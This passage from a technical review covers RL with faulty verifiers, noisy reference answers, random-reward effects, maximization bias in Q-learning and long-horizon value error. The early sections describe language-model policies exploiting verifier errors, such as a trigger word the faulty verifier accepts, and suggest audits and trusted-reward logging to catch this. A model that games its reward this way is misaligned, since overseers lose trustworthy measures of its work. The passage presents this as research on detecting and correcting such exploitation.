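The proposed remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers. The correction lowers the probability of the wrong answers the audit finds, after removing any part of the update that would change how fast the acceptance rate grows. At the same acceptance rate, fewer wrong answers among those accepted means more right ones. On the digit task, accuracy was 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited, 95.2% when a random quarter were, and 2.2% without audits. Auditing a quarter probably worked well because all the accepted errors followed one pattern. The theoretical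 guarantee requires audits that cover every accepted error the policy can produce.

Egashira and colleagues tried the simpler approach of replacing the faulty verifier with the perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier once every ten steps turned most plateaus into delays. The programming word still caused a collapse at that rate, but not when every second step used the perfect verifier. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so it contributed nothing to the gradient and the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

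### Wrong reference answers

If the answer key is wrong on a question, the verifier makes both kinds of error, rejecting every right answer and accepting one particular wrong one. Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that wrong answer keys did surprisingly little harm. A model trained only on incorrect reference answers scored within 5 points on MATH-500 of one trained on correct answers.

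Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of those incorrect answers were right. The labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. In a sample of 20, eight were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers and the original key listed only one, or because the checker had not recognized an equivalent expression. To find the others, they took four steps:

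1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem.
2. A symbolic checker compared the supposedly wrong labels with these lists.
3. GPT-5 looked for equivalent answers that the symbolic checker had missed.
4. The researchers inspected samples by hand and revised the instructions to GPT-5 when they found mistakes. The final sample of 100 contained none.

They removed 16.4% of the labels, which left 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers, though some correct labels may remain. If 16.4% were the true share of correct labels, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels only about 1% of the time.

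Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the cleaned set of wrong answers. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on AIME and AMC, two other sets of competition problems. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box worked at least as well as training on the wrong answers. Training with random numbers as reference answers lowered the model's accuracy by 6.7 to 27.8 points.

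The wrong labels were easy to learn because they were mistakes the model already tended to make. The model's average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels. Its best single attempt was still better than the untrained model's, perhaps because it learned the expected format. But when Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than before training. Its responses were also 5% to 24% shorter than those of the model trained on correct labels.

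Damage increased steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. At 50%, Zhu and Kang tested five alternatives to GRPO: Dr. GRPO; SAPO, which adapts the clipping; DAPO, which changes the clipping and discards groups with identical rewards; TIS, which corrects for differences between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model; and the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, which was given the true noise rate. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct labels.

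Forward correction fails here because it uses one average error rate for every question, while the actual rate depends on whether the answer key is correct. The checker rejects few right answers when the key is correct and all of them when it is wrong.

These results seem to contradict Lv and colleagues' experiment, in which Qwen2.5-7B tolerated reversed rewards on 40% of questions. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the type of noise. Reversing the rewards for a question favors all of its wrong answers equally, while a label taken from the model's own mistakes favors a wrong answer that the model is already likely to give. At moderate noise rates, though, the measured losses on MATH-500 are similar. Lv and colleagues found a loss of 3.8 points, and the smallest loss among the five algorithms at 50% noise was a little over 3 points.

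Zhu and Kang also studied human errors in Text2SQL, the task of turning a question in plain language into a database query. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset, and corrected 372 of them (62%). One researcher proposed each correction, a second checked it, and another settled disagreements. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. For a fair comparison, they tested the models on a set of 498 examples, 161 of which another group had already corrected.

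Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on corrected data. Forward correction did not help consistently and left models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected data. These results are stronger than those for math because the errors are real and all five models showed the same effect. They also show how much accuracy can improve from correcting a training set of only 600 examples.

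### Why random rewards raised test scores

Shao and colleagues also reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Researchers have proposed three main explanations: clipping, test contamination and model strength.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which usually limits the relative change in a token's probability to 20% per update. An update can therefore raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.60, but a probability of 0.010 only to 0.012. They argue that this favors behaviors the model already has, including reasoning in code, which helps Qwen with math problems.

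Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give strong evidence against this explanation. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. Accuracy often rose when they switched clipping off and could fall when they left it on. Clipping made the model's outputs less varied, but accuracy didn't consistently depend on how varied they were.

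*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that the model's training data included the test problems. When given part of the text, the model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. The model completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, which was published after the model. Random rewards might therefore help it recall memorized solutions. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse.

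Part of the apparent gain may also come from how researchers test the model. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format considerably lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the improvement during training only recovered the score the untrained model achieved without that format.

Chen and colleagues favor model strength as the explanation for gains under random rewards. With such rewards, a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved on MATH-500 from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, although a later series of oversized updates undid the gain. QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model, improved early in training on AIME problems. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains on MATH-500, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when it trained on the harder AIME problems. These results show that the effect isn't limited to one model family. They don't rule out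 contamination, because Chen and colleagues say that the distilled Llama's base model and teacher both show signs of it on MATH-500.

Their mathematical argument also leaves a gap, because it can explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards but not why they improve. They define the damage from random rewards as the total advantage right answers should have received minus the total those answers did receive. If $n$ of $G$ answers are right, the expected damage is $n(G-n)/G$. For 16 answers, it is 4.0 if eight are right and 1.75 if 14 are right, so strong models suffer less. But $n(G-n)/G$ is also the total advantage that a perfect verifier would have given the right answers. Random rewards therefore give right answers zero advantage on average, however strong the model is.

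The arithmetic test of Wu and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. They reason that if the model's strength were the cause, it should also have gained on new problems. But the model may have been weak at long calculations, in which case both explanations predict no gain. Gupta and Joshi, whose review covers studies up to September 2026, still consider the question open because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The clipping explanation has the strongest evidence against it. Separating the other two would require testing a strong model on problems that are within its ability and newer than its training data.

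### Checks to run during training

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicts how well it will train a policy. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that classified answers far more accurately than a standard rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another study, a judge that worked through a checklist trained better policies than reward models that had scored higher on a benchmark. Accuracy does predict large differences in training results. Judges with at most 81% accuracy made one policy worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% improved it.

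One reason a verifier's error rates can change during training is that the policy's answers change as it improves. In a study outside reinforcement learning, a verifier without reference answers accepted 32% of the wrong answers from a weak model but 83% of those from a strong one, whose mistakes were presumably more convincing. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately, on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training. The method of Cai and colleagues checks only rejected answers, so it would miss every false positive.

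They also recommend logging a trusted reward alongside the training reward. A developer could have experts or a more expensive verifier grade a random sample of answers at each checkpoint. If the training reward rises while the trusted reward stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting an error. Larger samples can detect smaller error rates. If 100 accepted answers contain no mistakes, the true share of mistakes could still be about 3%. Output diversity is not a good substitute for this check, since Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve both when diversity rose and when it fell.

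Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, can distinguish models that have the same pass@1. A model that solves every problem half the time and one that always solves the same half of the problems both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with 16 attempts per problem, the first would solve nearly all of them and the second only half. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, rewarding near misses raised OLMo's pass@1 from 16.2% to 54.3% but lowered its pass@16 from 75.8% to 70.4%. Sampling settings also affect these comparisons. The untrained Qwen model reached a pass@1 of 53.3% when they made its sampling less random.

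A result from a single model may not apply to others. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and many tested it on benchmarks that it may have memorized. Gupta and Joshi ask researchers to test more than one model family, repeat runs with different random seeds, and use problems published after the models. They also suggest training one comparison model with random rewards and another with rewards for format alone. If either improves as much as the main model, the gain is not evidence that the verifier taught the main model to solve the problems.

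## Overestimation when an agent picks the highest value estimate

An agent that picks the action with the highest value estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. The chosen action's value is therefore overestimated on average, even if the errors for each action average zero. A policy can similarly learn to exploit a verifier's errors, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward, but overestimation occurs even when every reward is correct.

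Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, makes this choice inside its training target. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$, Q-learning moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The maximum reflects the assumption that the agent will take the best action from $s'$ onwards. Suppose three actions are all worth 10 and their estimates are 9, 10 and 11. The estimates are right on average, but the target uses 11, whichever action has that estimate. This overestimation is known as maximization bias.

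### How large the bias can get

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bias for $m$ equally good actions whose estimates have independent errors, spread uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The largest error is below $x$ only if all $m$ errors are, which has probability $\big(\tfrac{x+\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}\big)^m$. The average of the largest error is therefore

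$$c = \varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

With one action there is no bias. With two it is $\varepsilon/3$, and with ten it is $0.82\varepsilon$.

Bootstrapping then passes the bias back to earlier steps. If every backup adds $c$, the total excess is $c(\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)$, which approaches $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$. For ten actions and a discount of 0.99, that is about $81\varepsilon$. Suppose the only reward is 1, at a goal, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. No true value exceeds 1, but estimates far from the goal approach 4. Because the estimates rise with distance from the goal, they lead the agent away from it. This happens at any discount above $1/(1+c)$, which is 0.961 in this example.

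The $81\varepsilon$ figure is close to a worst case because it assumes that all actions are equally good at every step and that each backup brings new, independent errors. If the best action is ahead of the others by more than $2\varepsilon$, errors can't change the choice and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected a large bias in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, and a small one in games with few good moves. Errors that shift all the estimates in a state by the same amount also create no bias, because they don't affect which action looks best.

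Even one biased backup can do harm on a long path, because discounting makes the values of neighboring states nearly equal. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.0094, whatever the discount factor.

They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal behind an obstacle. Their best method learned the task at lower discount factors but failed completely at 0.98. With one type of neural network, estimates often exceeded the correct values by 10 or more, although the largest reward was 1. These measurements are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from one small task and the networks of the time.

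### Using a second estimate

In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) proposed learning two sets of value estimates from different experience. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value. If the first set overrates an action by chance, the second is no more likely to overrate that action than any other. But the method can underestimate the highest value, because the first set sometimes picks a worse action by mistake and the target then uses that action's lower value. Each set also learns from only half of the updates.

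Double DQN (2015) applies the idea to DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari games. DQN already uses a delayed copy of the network to compute the targets. In Double DQN, the current network picks the action and the copy evaluates it, which adds almost no computation. But the copy is an older version of the same network and shares many of its errors, so selection and evaluation are only partly separated.

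TD3, which Scott Fujimoto and colleagues published in 2018, is for continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints. It can't compare infinitely many actions, so it trains a policy network to choose the action with the highest estimated value. This favors actions whose values are overestimated, just as taking the maximum does. TD3 therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target.

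A small example shows how these remedies differ. Take two actions, the better of which is worth 1. Each critic's estimate of each action is either 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, independently and with equal probability. The correct target is 1, and the table gives the average target under each rule:

| How the algorithm forms the target | Other action also worth 1 | Other action worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
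| Highest estimate of one critic | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Highest average of two critics | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| One critic picks, the other evaluates | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| One critic picks, the lower estimate counts | 0.93 | 0.88 |

The minimum underestimates because it can cancel a high error but not a low one. If the first critic rates an action 1.3, the second rates it 1.3 or 0.7, and the lower estimate averages 1. If the first critic rates it 0.7, the lower estimate is 0.7 either way. With the uniform errors of Thrun and Schwartz, the minimum of two estimates for a single action is on average $\varepsilon/3$ too low. If every backup added this error, the total would approach $-33\varepsilon$ at a discount of 0.99.

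Underestimates usually do less damage because the agent doesn't seek out underrated actions. But by avoiding them, it collects no evidence that would correct the estimates.

Larger ensembles can reduce the noise itself. Averaging ten critics with independent errors cuts the typical error, and roughly the bias, to about a third. This requires training ten networks, and the benefit is smaller in practice because critics that learn from the same data share some errors. Taking the minimum of all ten would underestimate values too much, with an average error of $-0.82\varepsilon$ for a single action.

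Soft actor-critic, the basis of several current methods, also uses the minimum of two critics. A newer remedy compares estimates with recorded episodes. Ignoring the discount, if an agent collected a reward of 2 between two states and the later state has an estimated value of 10, the earlier state should be worth at least 12. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) penalizes estimates that violate such inequalities. In a random environment, the penalties add their own bias because a recorded episode may have been lucky. PPO and GRPO avoid maximization bias because they don't take a maximum over value estimates.

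### Learning from a fixed dataset

When an agent can act during training, overestimation partly corrects itself. The agent tries the overrated action, gets a disappointing return and lowers the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning can't make this correction because it uses only recorded episodes. Suppose every recorded driver slowed down at a certain bend. The critic still outputs a value for speeding up there, but the data contain no outcome to correct it against. If that value is too high, the maximum selects it and bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier states, and further training on the same data doesn't fix this.

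Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested training critics to predict low values where data are sparse. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, follows a similar idea. For each recorded action $a$ in state $s$, it adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\Big).$$

Suppose the recorded action and one alternative both have an estimate of 1, and a second alternative has an estimate of 3. The penalty pushes the estimate of 3 down with strength $0.79\alpha$, the other alternative's estimate down with strength $0.11\alpha$, and the recorded action's estimate up with strength $0.89\alpha$. The penalty does this even when the estimates are correct, so the agent may miss a good action that the dataset rarely contains. It is also hard to choose $\alpha$ without new experience to test it on.

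In-sample methods avoid evaluating unrecorded actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues, estimates the value of the best recorded actions with an asymmetric squared loss, which gives more weight to targets above the current estimate. If half of the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, ordinary squared loss gives the state a value of 0.5. With a weight of 0.9 on higher targets and 0.1 on lower ones, the value is 0.9. Overestimates of unrecorded actions can't raise this value, but the loss still favors recorded actions that the critic overrates.

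In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Jeon and Lee (2026) stop picking the highest value estimate in part of training. Their agent has to reach a goal, which has value $\gamma^k$ when it is $k$ steps away. If a recorded route passes through an intermediate point, the value of the whole route is the product of the values of its two parts. For parts of 20 and 30 steps at a discount of 0.99, that is $0.82 \times 0.74 = 0.61$. The algorithm doesn't choose among alternatives when it multiplies these values, so it can't favor an overestimated one.

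This product measures only the recorded route, which may be a detour. A second loss, asymmetric in the same way as IQL's, therefore lets the method find shortcuts across different episodes. On the five hardest long tasks in the paper's benchmark, the combined method scored 64 on average, compared with 55 for the best earlier method. Removing either loss made it worse. The method also learns short segments before long ones, so the gain doesn't come only from avoiding selection.

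### Training critics by classification

Another approach keeps the same target but changes how the critic fits it. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, replaced squared loss with cross-entropy, partly because they expected a classifier to overfit noisy targets less. Their preferred method, HL-Gauss, divides the range of possible values into bins and turns each target into a smooth histogram around it. If the bins are 0.1 wide and the target is 0.55, about 50% of the histogram lies in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, 23% in each neighboring bin and 2% in each of the next two. The critic learns to predict this histogram, and the mean of its prediction is the value estimate.

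The gradient of squared loss is proportional to the error, so a target that is off by 10 has ten times the effect of one that is off by 1. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the critic's logits is bounded, so a single bad target has less influence. But the best prediction under cross-entropy is the average of the target histograms, and its mean is close to the average target. If taking the maximum makes the targets too high on average, a classification critic will also learn values that are too high. Classification can reduce maximization bias only indirectly, by making the estimates less noisy.

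Farebrother and colleagues found that HL-Gauss did substantially better than squared loss across 60 Atari games, and that its peak performance was 67% higher in simulated robotic manipulation. Predicting a histogram while still training with squared loss brought no gain on Atari, so cross-entropy itself appears to be important.

Their evidence about noise is weaker. In one experiment on recorded Atari games, they added a random number between 0 and $\eta$ to each reward, with $\eta$ up to 1. As $\eta$ increased, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared loss. However, this noise averages $\eta/2$ rather than zero, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of random error. It also adds a systematic bonus to every step, which can raise a value by as much as 50 when $\eta = 1$ and the discount is 0.99.

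Another experiment switched off "sticky actions", a setting in which the game repeats the previous action 25% of the time. According to the paper's text, HL-Gauss beat squared loss with sticky actions and only matched it without them, which would suggest that randomness explains the gain. But according to the graph's caption, HL-Gauss won only without sticky actions, which contradicts the text.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

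*Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes classification critics as widely adopted and names SimbaV2 and BRC as current methods that use them. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) and *FERPO* (2026) both use HL-Gauss.

Later work supports the gains but often explains them differently. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025), in *XQC*, compared 12 critic designs on a simulated dog learning to trot. Cross-entropy made the curvature of the loss more even across directions, which makes gradient descent more efficient. They combined it with two kinds of normalization, and the resulting algorithm matched or beat strong competitors across 55 control tasks. Their explanation is about optimization and does not depend on noise in the targets.

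In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to prefer cross-entropy to squared loss when the best policy almost always earns the maximum reward. With $n$ examples, the reward lost by choosing worse actions then shrinks roughly as $1/n$ under cross-entropy, whereas squared loss can leave prediction errors that shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof assumes that the critic can represent the true values, and the experiments cover only one task, balancing a pendulum.

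For language models, *Start Classifying* (2026) changed only the critic's loss in PPO. On five sets of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 15.9% when trained with squared loss and 18.7% with HL-Gauss. Putting each target entirely in one bin, without HL-Gauss's smoothing, gave 14.9%, so the smoothing matters too. The squared-loss critic was overconfident on attempts likely to fail, and HL-Gauss reduced this error. PPO takes no maximum over value estimates, so a reduction in maximization bias can't explain the gain. The tests cover only Qwen models with 4 to 7 billion parameters.

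Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026), in *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, ran a cleaner experiment by adding zero-mean noise to the training targets. They compared a standard critic with a flow-matching critic, which starts from a random number and moves it to the value estimate in several small steps. The standard critic's performance fell faster as the noise grew. Zero-mean errors can therefore harm training, but the comparison did not include HL-Gauss. A direct test of the original claim would add the same noise to the targets of an HL-Gauss critic and a squared-loss critic, with everything else equal.

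## How value errors add up over a long horizon

Overestimation arises when an agent chooses between actions. With bootstrapping, value errors also build up along a fixed sequence of actions, at a rate that depends on whether the errors at later steps are random or systematic.

### The sum of later residuals

In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, Xu and colleagues derive the sum of residuals for a simple case. A fixed policy takes $H$ steps in an environment without randomness or discounting, and we know the value at the end, which might be 0 because the task is over. Let $Q_t$ be the critic's estimate at step $t$ and $Q_t^\pi$ the true value. The Bellman residual is

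$$e_t = Q_t - r_t - Q_{t+1}.$$

The true values leave no such gap, since $Q_t^\pi = r_t + Q_{t+1}^\pi$. If we write $\epsilon_t = Q_t - Q_t^\pi$ for the value error and subtract one equation from the other, the reward cancels and

$$\epsilon_t = e_t + \epsilon_{t+1}.$$

The error at each step is therefore the residual at that step plus the error at the next. Repeating the substitution up to the end, where the error is zero, gives

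$$\epsilon_t = e_t + e_{t+1} + \dots + e_{H-1}.$$

This holds for any critic at any point in training. For example, suppose every step gives a reward of −1, so the true value 100 steps from the end is −100, and the critic's estimates are all 10% too close to zero. It estimates −90 at 100 steps from the end and −89.1 at 99. The residual is $-90 + 1 + 89.1 = 0.1$, and it is the same at every step. The 100 residuals add up to 10, which is the error in the estimate 100 steps from the end.

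Residuals that average zero and are only weakly correlated partly cancel, and their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of steps. The training loss $L$ is the average squared residual, so the typical error at the start is about

$$\sqrt{H \times L}.$$

With residuals of size 0.1, the loss is 0.01 in every row of this table:

| Steps to the end | Typical error, random residuals | Error, residuals of one sign |
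|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

A small training loss is therefore no evidence that the values are accurate. A better check is to run the policy and compare the critic's estimates with the actual returns, although this isn't possible in offline learning.

The accumulated error can be larger or smaller than the square-root estimate. Residuals that tend to alternate in sign can cancel almost completely. If the critic stores a separate number for every state and trains until it converges, all the residuals vanish, so no error accumulates. Neural networks leave residuals because they have limited capacity, train for a limited time, and take their targets from a delayed copy of the critic.

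A large value error doesn't always lead to bad decisions. A critic whose estimates are all 10% too close to zero still ranks every pair of states correctly, and errors at neighboring steps differ by only one residual. Value errors cause bad decisions when an agent compares routes that share few of their remaining steps. If the estimates for two 10,000-step routes each have an independent random error of about 10, the agent can't reliably pick the better route when their true values differ by 5.

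### Discounting and the classical bounds

With a discount factor $\gamma$, a residual $k$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^k$ as much. If no residual is larger than $\delta$, the value error can't exceed

$$\delta\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Residuals of size $\delta$ that all have the same sign push the value error to the classical worst-case bound, $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, on a long enough task. For $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 10 at a discount of 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.9999. Uncorrelated residuals of the same size give typical errors of only 0.7 and 7, because the variance of the error levels off at $\delta^2/(1-\gamma^2)$. In *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, Song, Park and Lee (2026) prove a bound of the same form for a critic that receives new zero-mean noise in every update.

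Bounds on the quality of the resulting policy are looser still. If each estimate can be off by $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, choosing the wrong action can lower the return by up to twice that amount, and the agent may make this mistake at every step. The total loss can reach $2\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 2,000 in the example with a discount of 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 100, so every policy satisfies the bound.

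A lower discount factor limits how much the errors add up, but it also makes distant rewards harder to detect. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away adds only 0.00004 to the value of the current state, far less than the errors above.

### How many steps to back up

The critic can add up $n$ recorded rewards before using its own estimate, rather than just one. A task of $H$ steps then has only $H/n$ links between estimates, so fewer residuals add up. Each update also carries information about a distant reward back $n$ steps instead of one.

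The disadvantage is that the target includes whatever the recorded agent did during those $n$ steps. Suppose a robot picks up a cube correctly and drops it three steps later. With a ten-step target, the drop lowers the estimated value of picking up the cube, although a better policy would have held on to the cube. A one-step target avoids this by using the critic's estimate of what the current policy would achieve from the next state.

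Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate formula for the squared error at the start:

$$\epsilon_0^2 \;\approx\; \frac{H}{n}\,L \;+\; \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^2 H^2 \bar A^2.$$

The first term comes from the residuals. In the second, $\bar A$ is the average advantage of the recorded actions, measured against the policy the critic is supposed to evaluate. If that policy is close to optimal, the recorded actions are on average no better than its own, so $\bar A$ is zero or negative and the bias keeps the same sign. For $H = 1{,}000$ and $L = 0.01$, the formula gives these errors:

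| Backup length | Average advantage −0.001 | Average advantage −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 steps | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| 100 steps | 1.0 | 9.9 |

In the first case, the recorded actions lose only 1 over the whole task, which is less than the error from the residuals. In the second case, they lose 10, and even a two-step backup is worse than a one-step backup, with an error of 5.5. Ten-step backups stop helping when the average advantage falls below about −0.0033. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the second term is systematic.

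These calculations hold the loss at 0.01 for every backup length $n$. In practice the loss changes with $n$, because each length gives the critic a different target to fit, and in a random environment a sum of many rewards varies more than a single reward. The formula also treats the residuals as random, so it understates the benefit of longer backups when the residuals share a sign.

### One-step and multi-step learning in experiments

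*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data alone can overcome a long horizon. The researchers recorded up to one billion transitions for each of four simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times as many as in standard offline datasets. The tasks were moving eight cubes, solving two versions of a button puzzle, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. To remove other difficulties, they gave the agents exact state information instead of camera images and checked that the data covered the necessary behavior.

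None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, and all four failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Performance often stopped improving well before the dataset reached a billion transitions. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem. Changing the learning rate, batch size and other settings didn't solve it either.

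Park and colleagues ran a cleaner test in a simulated combination lock, which has $H$ states in a row and two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, the other sends it back to the start, and every step gives a reward of $-1$. They trained one critic with one-step targets and another with 64-step targets, on data chosen so that both should learn the same optimal values. The two critics had similar training losses, but the one-step critic had much larger value errors, and these grew with distance from the end. The residual sum predicts this pattern. Larger networks and slower learning rates did little to reduce the errors.

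Park and colleagues changed only the backup length of one method and got better results on many of the robot tasks, including at the largest dataset sizes. Their robot recordings came from scripted policies, and multi-step returns rely on short recorded segments being close to optimal.

Fixed multi-step backups are less reliable elsewhere. In Song and colleagues' experiments, which used much smaller datasets, these backups lowered average success from 38% to 35% on manipulation tasks and from 49% to 24% on navigation tasks. Abraham and colleagues varied the backup length on a sparse-reward version of the humanoid maze. One-step learning never reached the goal, while four-step backups succeeded 38.4% of the time and 64-step backups 6.1%.

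Xu and colleagues reproduced the trade-off on the combination lock by replacing some recorded actions with wrong ones. At the highest rate, 2.2% of the actions after the first were wrong, so only a quarter of the 64-step recordings had no mistakes. The 64-step critic was accurate on clean data but became much less accurate once the data contained mistakes. The mistakes did not affect the one-step critic, but it became less accurate on longer locks.

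On clean data, the one-step critic's error grew about a thousandfold when the lock grew from 512 to 4,096 states. Under the formula, eight times as many residuals of the same size and pattern would increase the error at most eightfold, so the residuals must also have become larger or more alike in sign. A likely reason is that a million updates were too few to carry the end value back through 4,096 states one step at a time.

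### Action chunks

An action chunk is a short sequence of actions that the policy commits to. The critic assigns one value to the whole chunk, so with chunks of ten actions it bootstraps once every ten steps. Song and colleagues show that the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ becomes $1/(1-\gamma^{h})$ for chunks of length $h$. With a discount of 0.99 and ten actions per chunk, the factor falls from 100 to 10.5.

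Chunks avoid the bias of multi-step returns because the critic credits the outcome to the full sequence of actions. In the cube example, the chunk that ends with a drop gets a low value, but another chunk that starts with the same correct grip can still get a high value.

An agent that commits to a chunk of actions can't react until the chunk ends. If the cube slips after two steps, the robot still carries out the remaining eight actions. When the best behavior depends on what happens during the chunk, even a perfectly trained chunk critic undervalues the state. Chunks also make actions harder to choose. A robot arm with five controls needs 40 numbers for a chunk of eight actions, and a humanoid with 21 controls needs 168.

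Song and colleagues try to keep the benefits of both approaches. They train a chunk critic and penalize an ordinary one-step critic for departing from it. The final policy still chooses one action at a time. The method requires two critics and two sets of policies, and its performance depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. Average success on manipulation tasks was 76%, compared with 57% for chunks alone and 38% for one-step learning.

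### Hierarchy

A hierarchical agent divides the task between two policies. The high-level policy picks a subgoal, such as a point partway through the maze, and the low-level policy picks the actions to reach it.

*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy example from earlier work to explain why this reduces the effect of noise. An agent on a line has to reach a goal $T$ steps to its right. The critic estimates the distance to the goal with a random error proportional to that distance. Suppose the error's standard deviation is 10% of the distance. At 100 steps from the goal, the states on either side of the agent have true values of −99 and −101, and each estimate is typically off by about 10. An agent that compares the two estimates moves the wrong way 44% of the time.

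A high-level policy compares points ten steps to the left and right, which have values of −110 and −90. The noise is about the same but the difference is ten times as large, so the policy chooses the wrong direction only 8% of the time. The low-level policy, whose subgoal is ten steps away, also chooses the wrong direction 8% of the time. Together they move the wrong way on about 15% of steps.

A two-level hierarchy delays the problem but doesn't remove it. With the goal 1,000 steps away and the same ten-step subgoals, the hierarchical agent moves the wrong way 45% of the time, compared with 49% for the flat one. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop using values to choose subgoals. They train a generative model on the states that recorded trajectories reached a fixed number of steps later, and steer its samples towards the goal. They report the largest gains in mazes. The quality of the subgoals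 then depends on the data instead of the critic, and the model may propose poor ones where recordings are sparse.

Park and colleagues kept value-based subgoals in their own method, SHARSA. It samples several subgoals from a model of the recorded behavior, picks the one with the highest value, and imitates the recorded actions that lead there. The high-level critic backs up over many steps at once, so SHARSA shortens the horizon for both the critic and the policy. It was the only method in their study with more than trivial success on all four tasks, but it didn't master all of them even with a billion transitions. Its multi-step returns are also biased when the recorded segments are poor.

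Jeon and Lee's recursive method shortens the sequence of dependent estimates in another way, by always splitting a recorded route in half. The value for a 1,024-step route then depends on ten levels of earlier estimates instead of more than a thousand. When Jeon and Lee trained long routes before short ones, instead of after, success in the humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%. The method assumes an environment without randomness, because with randomness the value of a route is generally not the product of the values of its halves.

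### Inequality penalties

Abraham and colleagues keep one-step targets and add two penalties for estimates that contradict the recorded rewards. One raises an estimate that is lower than the recorded rewards plus a later estimate. The other lowers a later estimate if it implies a return above the best value at an earlier state. A poor recorded action does no harm here because it only makes these limits easier to satisfy.

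On the humanoid maze where 64-step backups succeeded 6.1% of the time, this method succeeded 75.7% of the time with recordings of the same length. The penalties also kept the estimates in a plausible range. Every reward in that task is −1 or 0, so no true value is positive, yet in 14 of 15 one-step runs the average estimate became positive and grew, passing 900 in places. These errors are too large to be a sum of small random residuals, and self-reinforcing overestimation is a more likely cause.

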